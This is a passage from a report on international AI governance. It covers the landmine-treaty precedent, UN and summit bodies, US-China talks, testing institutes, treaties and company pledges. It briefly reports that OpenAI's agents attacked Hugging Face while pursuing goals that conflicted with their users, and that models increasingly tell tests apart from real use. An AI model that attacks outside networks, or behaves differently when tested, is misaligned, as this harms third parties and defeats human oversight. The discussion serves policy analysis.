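Thirty years earlier, opponents of landmines met the same obstacle under the same convention. Surgeons working for the ICRC had documented what mines did to civilians, and a large coalition of charities campaigned for a ban. In 1996 the ICRC also addressed the military case for mines with a study of 26 conflicts, supported by serving and retired officers. The study concluded that the limited military value of anti-personnel mines did not justify the suffering they caused.

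In May 1996 the convention's members tightened the restrictions on mines but did not ban them. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated it outside the convention, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In all, 122 countries signed, but Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

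Members of the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and they would have had much less reason to do so without it. The treaty's effect on casualties is harder to measure. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The ICRC credits the treaty with much of this decline, but several wars had also ended and clearance teams had removed many old mines. The treaty probably helped the clearance teams by setting deadlines and attracting money.

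By 2024 the recorded number had risen again, to about 6,300. Much of the increase since 2013 came from new wars and from homemade mines laid by armed groups, which are not parties to the treaty. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower argues that the ban also influenced countries that had not joined it. The United States, for example, had almost stopped using anti-personnel mines, but decided in November 2024 to give some to Ukraine.

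In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They border Russia, which has laid mines across much of Ukraine. A member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for.

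All five countries had belonged to the Ottawa treaty for more than a decade, and Poland had destroyed its stockpile of about a million mines, so these departures do not show that the treaty never worked. But the treaty requires members to keep the ban whatever their enemies do, and some governments were no longer willing to when they feared an invasion.

### Waiting for consensus or starting with the willing

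Deciding by consensus has kept the main military powers in the talks on autonomous weapons, but it has not produced a binding rule in twelve years. Two more years of talks may improve the text but are unlikely to change the opponents' military reasons for refusing a treaty, and armies will keep building the weapons in the meantime.

Governments that are ready to negotiate could leave the talks, as Canada and its partners did, or use a majority vote in the General Assembly to start separate ones. The ICRC's president said in an earlier speech that treaties on the laws of war had influenced governments and arms makers even when some states had not ratified them. A treaty among willing governments might influence weapons makers in the same way if enough of their customers joined and insisted on human control.

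But a ban on autonomous weapons would offer its members less than the mine ban did. Many countries that joined the Ottawa treaty had mines on their own territory, and they benefited from clearance whatever Russia or the United States did. A country that gave up autonomous weapons would still face them if its enemy stayed outside the treaty. The governments that have just left the mine ban would probably be among the hardest to persuade. Negotiators could ease this concern by making the rules apply only when both sides in a war had joined, as the Geneva Convention of 1906 did. However, the treaty would then not cover wars involving Russia, Israel or the United States unless they joined.

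In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC still called the November conference "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Treaty supporters have good reason to use the convention's talks until 2028, because they can take the text elsewhere if one or two governments block it again. They would need to prepare that alternative now, since Axworthy's plan depended on enough governments being ready to follow him.

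Starting a treaty with only the countries willing to sign makes less sense for limits on training frontier AI. Anti-personnel mines were cheap and many countries had them, so a treaty without the great powers could still remove tens of millions of mines. Very few countries have companies that train frontier models, and an agreement without the United States and China would not cover most of that training.

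## What international AI institutions have done since 2023

Before 2023, governments had agreed on little about AI beyond general principles, such as those the OECD adopted in 2019. Since then, they have set up two scientific assessments, a series of summits and a network of testing institutes, and they have negotiated a treaty. AI companies have also signed several sets of promises. None of the bodies that include both the United States and China can inspect a developer or punish anyone.

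### Scientific assessment

Governments commissioned the review that became the International AI Safety Report at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and the British government provides its secretariat. About thirty countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, named representatives to advise him. Around a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, which came out in January 2025.

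The review covers what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well known safeguards work. Like the IPCC, it makes no policy recommendations. Its writers cannot require companies to hand over anything, so they rely on research that others choose to publish. The second edition, in February 2026, warned that some models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

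The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve as individuals for three years. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio also chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than if different people led them.

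The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas, including trends in AI research, economic effects and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report's main message was that governments need evidence to act well, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

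On 21 September the panel published its first short study of a single topic, the July attack on Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes its central argument. Better AI systems will make fewer of the mistakes that come from a lack of knowledge or skill. But when a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, better planning can make the problem worse, because the system becomes more effective at reaching that goal. The panel classed the Hugging Face attack as the second kind of problem. It also accepted part of the case that the attack was an engineering failure, finding faults in how OpenAI isolated its network, handled passwords and other credentials, monitored the agents and responded.

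The UN panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. This definition could be useful to governments because an inspector can test whether a company can stop its agents, even if no one has settled what the agents "want".

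Two months from incident to study is very fast for an international scientific body. The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce each main assessment. But the panel had to rely on what had been disclosed by OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI had let in. António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, though they are free to decline.

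### Summits and the UN dialogue

The Bletchley meeting began a series of summits. Each host has set its own agenda, and no permanent staff follows up on what governments promised at the previous summit.

| Summit | Main result | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Both signed |
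| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies made safety commitments; ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their testing institutes | The United States signed, China did not |
| Paris, February 2025 | About sixty countries signed a statement on open and inclusive AI | China signed, the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI | Both signed |

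Over time, the summit declarations gained signatories but dealt less with dangerous models. The organisers also changed the summits' names, from "safety" to "action" to "impact". Many of the newer participants have no frontier developers and care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it, so the change in focus was a reasonable response to what they wanted. It also made the declarations easy to sign. The American delegation endorsed the New Delhi declaration at the same summit where Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

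The UN has tried to give excluded countries a more regular place in the discussion. In 2024, its advisers compared seven leading AI initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. When the General Assembly created the scientific panel, it also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every UN member. The first session was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, a few days after the panel's preliminary report, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The chairs write a summary of the dialogue, which cannot make rules.

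AI also dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September 2026. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The next day, 23 September, the Security Council heard from the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue). They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

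Altman and Amodei run companies that any such standards would cover, and Delangue runs the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. They knew more about the incident than almost anyone else the Council could have invited. But as IPS Journal pointed out, only governments represented the Global South, so the Council heard no independent researcher or campaigner from the countries with the least influence over AI. The guests at the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, had included an academic from Beijing as well as a co-founder of Anthropic.

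### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but held no second round of talks while Joe Biden was president. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed in September 2026 alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the talks and agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at a summit in Washington later that week.

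The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China calls it an AI dialogue, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it is incomplete. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. American law does not yet meet the first condition, since OpenAI had no legal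 duty to disclose the July attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the US government might learn of it from the Chinese government.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, identified similar gaps. It proposed that the November talks define "major risk" and settle which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they should share, and what happens if a government fails to report. The last point would make the channel more like an agreement with penalties. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice, which would suit China's general preference for working through the UN.

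Even a well-designed hotline would leave each government to judge whether the other was telling the truth. The researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline "a step in the right direction", but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an attack by AI agents was not deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A government that had secretly ordered an attack could claim it was an accident. Records of what the agents did might help to distinguish a deliberate attack from an accident, if the governments agreed in advance to share them.

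The politics became more difficult before the next meeting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control.

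Bessent then announced on American television that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Bessent also changed his wording from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" within the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chose its own target could violate the first version but comply with the second. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower and clearer, and both governments recorded it in writing.

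United Daily News reported that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be a modest but useful step, because it would not require either country to slow down or open its laboratories.

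Few specialists expect much more soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship can support. In his view, this is partly because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees the talks as a way to build confidence.

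### Testing

The Seoul agreement led to an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

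The network has mainly done joint testing. In the first exercise, institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an openly published model from Meta, to see whether they would get the same results. They found that small differences in test setup could change a model's score considerably. Under an agreement that banned models above a certain level of danger, two governments could therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it was legal. Later exercises examined AI agents, including how well tests work in different languages.

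These exercises produce technical work, which the summits do not. But the network has no founding treaty and no authority over companies. An institute that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's agreement, unless its country's law provides otherwise. The network also depends on each government's continued interest in its national institute. In 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave competitiveness more weight in its mission.

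### Binding law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The signatories include Britain, the European Union, Canada, Japan and the United States, but not China. They must ensure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's rules directly or choose other measures that serve the same aims.

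Those options help explain why so many different governments could sign. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security and much of the research done before anyone uses a system. A conference of the treaty's members will review how they carry it out but cannot inspect or fine anyone. The treaty comes into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

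The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much stronger, though it is a regional law rather than a worldwide agreement. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

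American and Chinese developers must follow the Act if they want to sell in Europe, even though their governments had no vote on it. This resembles the pressure that keeps airlines to international standards, and it works only while access to the European market is worth the cost of complying. A developer could also use a dangerous model internally without selling it there. The Hugging Face attack came from a company's own testing, partly with an unreleased model.

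### Company pledges

Companies have made promises that cover more of their own work than any treaty does. In 2023 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima Process. The OECD now publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025.

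The Seoul commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish limits on the risks they would accept. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. METR counted twelve companies with such policies by 2025.

It is hard to tell how many of those policies exist because of the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit, so their compliance is almost no evidence that the promise had an effect. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs within days of the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, which is better evidence that it did. But each company chose its own limits and can rewrite them, and publishing a policy is much easier than stopping work on a valuable model.

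On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on what Trump calls super intelligence. According to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No other government signed, and no court can enforce the accord. It could still protect people abroad, because the signatories' models are used all over the world, but foreign governments would have no right to see the auditors' findings.

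### How the existing bodies compare

The table leaves out the company pledges, which did not create international bodies with members of their own.

| Body | United States and China inside? | Permanent staff | Secure money | Power to inspect | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | China; the United States for the first edition only | Small secretariat in Britain | No, relies on Britain | None | None |
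| UN scientific panel | Both as UN members, though the United States voted against its membership | UN staff | No, given the UN's shortage of cash | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to both | UN staff | No, for the same reason | None | None |
| AI summits | Both | None | No, each host pays | None | None |
| US–China dialogue | Both | None known | None known | None | None |
| Network of testing institutes | United States only | Employees of the national institutes | Depends on national budgets | Only with a company's consent or under national law | None |
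| Council of Europe convention | The United States signed; China did not | Council of Europe staff | Largely, from members' dues | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Neither, but it covers their companies in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fines |

Only the EU law has strong powers, and the EU could adopt it without American or Chinese consent. The bodies that both the United States and China have joined require very little of their members. Downs and his co-authors would expect this, because governments that dislike inspection can choose bodies without inspectors. These bodies could become stronger later, as the Montreal Protocol did, but the protocol's members had agreed from the start on a procedure for tightening its limits. None of these bodies has a similar procedure.

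Most of these institutions are also too new for their survival so far to be much evidence that they will last. They have small staffs or borrow staff from another organisation, and several could disappear if one or two governments lost interest. The summits continued after the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, though probably because the next declaration committed its signatories to so little.

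### Proposals for stronger institutions

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders made the best-known proposal. In *Governance of Superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA. Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, restrict their deployment and require audits. They wanted this authority to deal with catastrophic dangers and let individual countries decide questions such as what content a model may produce. At the Security Council in 2026, Altman and the other executives requested common tests and better disclosure. Both would be useful to such an authority, but neither requires one.

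In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues based their proposal partly on aviation. The organisation they proposed would certify countries, leave the inspection of companies to national regulators and rely on the kind of import ban that Ho and colleagues also describe. But most countries depend on American or Chinese AI models, and a government might find it much harder to do without the leading systems than to turn away one airline's planes and let its passengers fly with another. The plan also leaves out military AI.

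In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, doubted that governments would create one central body for AI. They expected a "regime complex", a set of separate institutions with overlapping tasks. Climate policy is already governed this way, through a UN treaty, development banks, scientific assessments and smaller clubs of countries. If one body is deadlocked, others can continue. But governments can also take each issue to whichever body suits them best, and several bodies may duplicate popular tasks and neglect unpopular ones. Their forecast has held up well. Two groups now review the science of AI, and no body inspects both American and Chinese developers.

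Others want a ban on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026) that governments should impose one now instead of waiting for another warning. The draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues, which would limit training and research, shows what a ban might involve. Governments would not have to decide which superintelligent systems were safe enough, but the leading powers would have to give up what may be the most valuable technology they could build.

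Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants countries to act without waiting for a treaty. He calls on every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A medium-sized country could adopt the first three measures on its own, but it could stop self-improvement work only within its territory.

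*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wrote it with Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW while it supervised the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons. Üzümcü has therefore seen what inspectors can achieve and what a government can hide from them.

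In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, with an emphasis on helping developing countries gain access to AI. Such a body could attract many members without asking them to accept inspection, and it would increase China's influence over how they use AI.

The proposal with the most government support is newer. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted a call for states to build on existing bodies and explore a new institution, though agreeing to explore one commits them to very little. According to dpa-AFX, the institution would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI passed certain levels of capability. The first two tasks resemble the IAEA's. The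 third would be unusual because it would oblige governments to meet before a disaster and not only after one.

In October a group of scientists asked for a narrower international body that would write standards for containing AI systems. Based on the UN panel's study of the Hugging Face attack, such standards might cover isolated networks, control of credentials and constant monitoring. According to Common Dreams, panel member Qinghua Lu told reporters that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems partly through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Companies already have reasons to stop their models from escaping, so they might accept containment standards more readily than limits on training. They would resist more if inspectors could make them shut down a model that failed.
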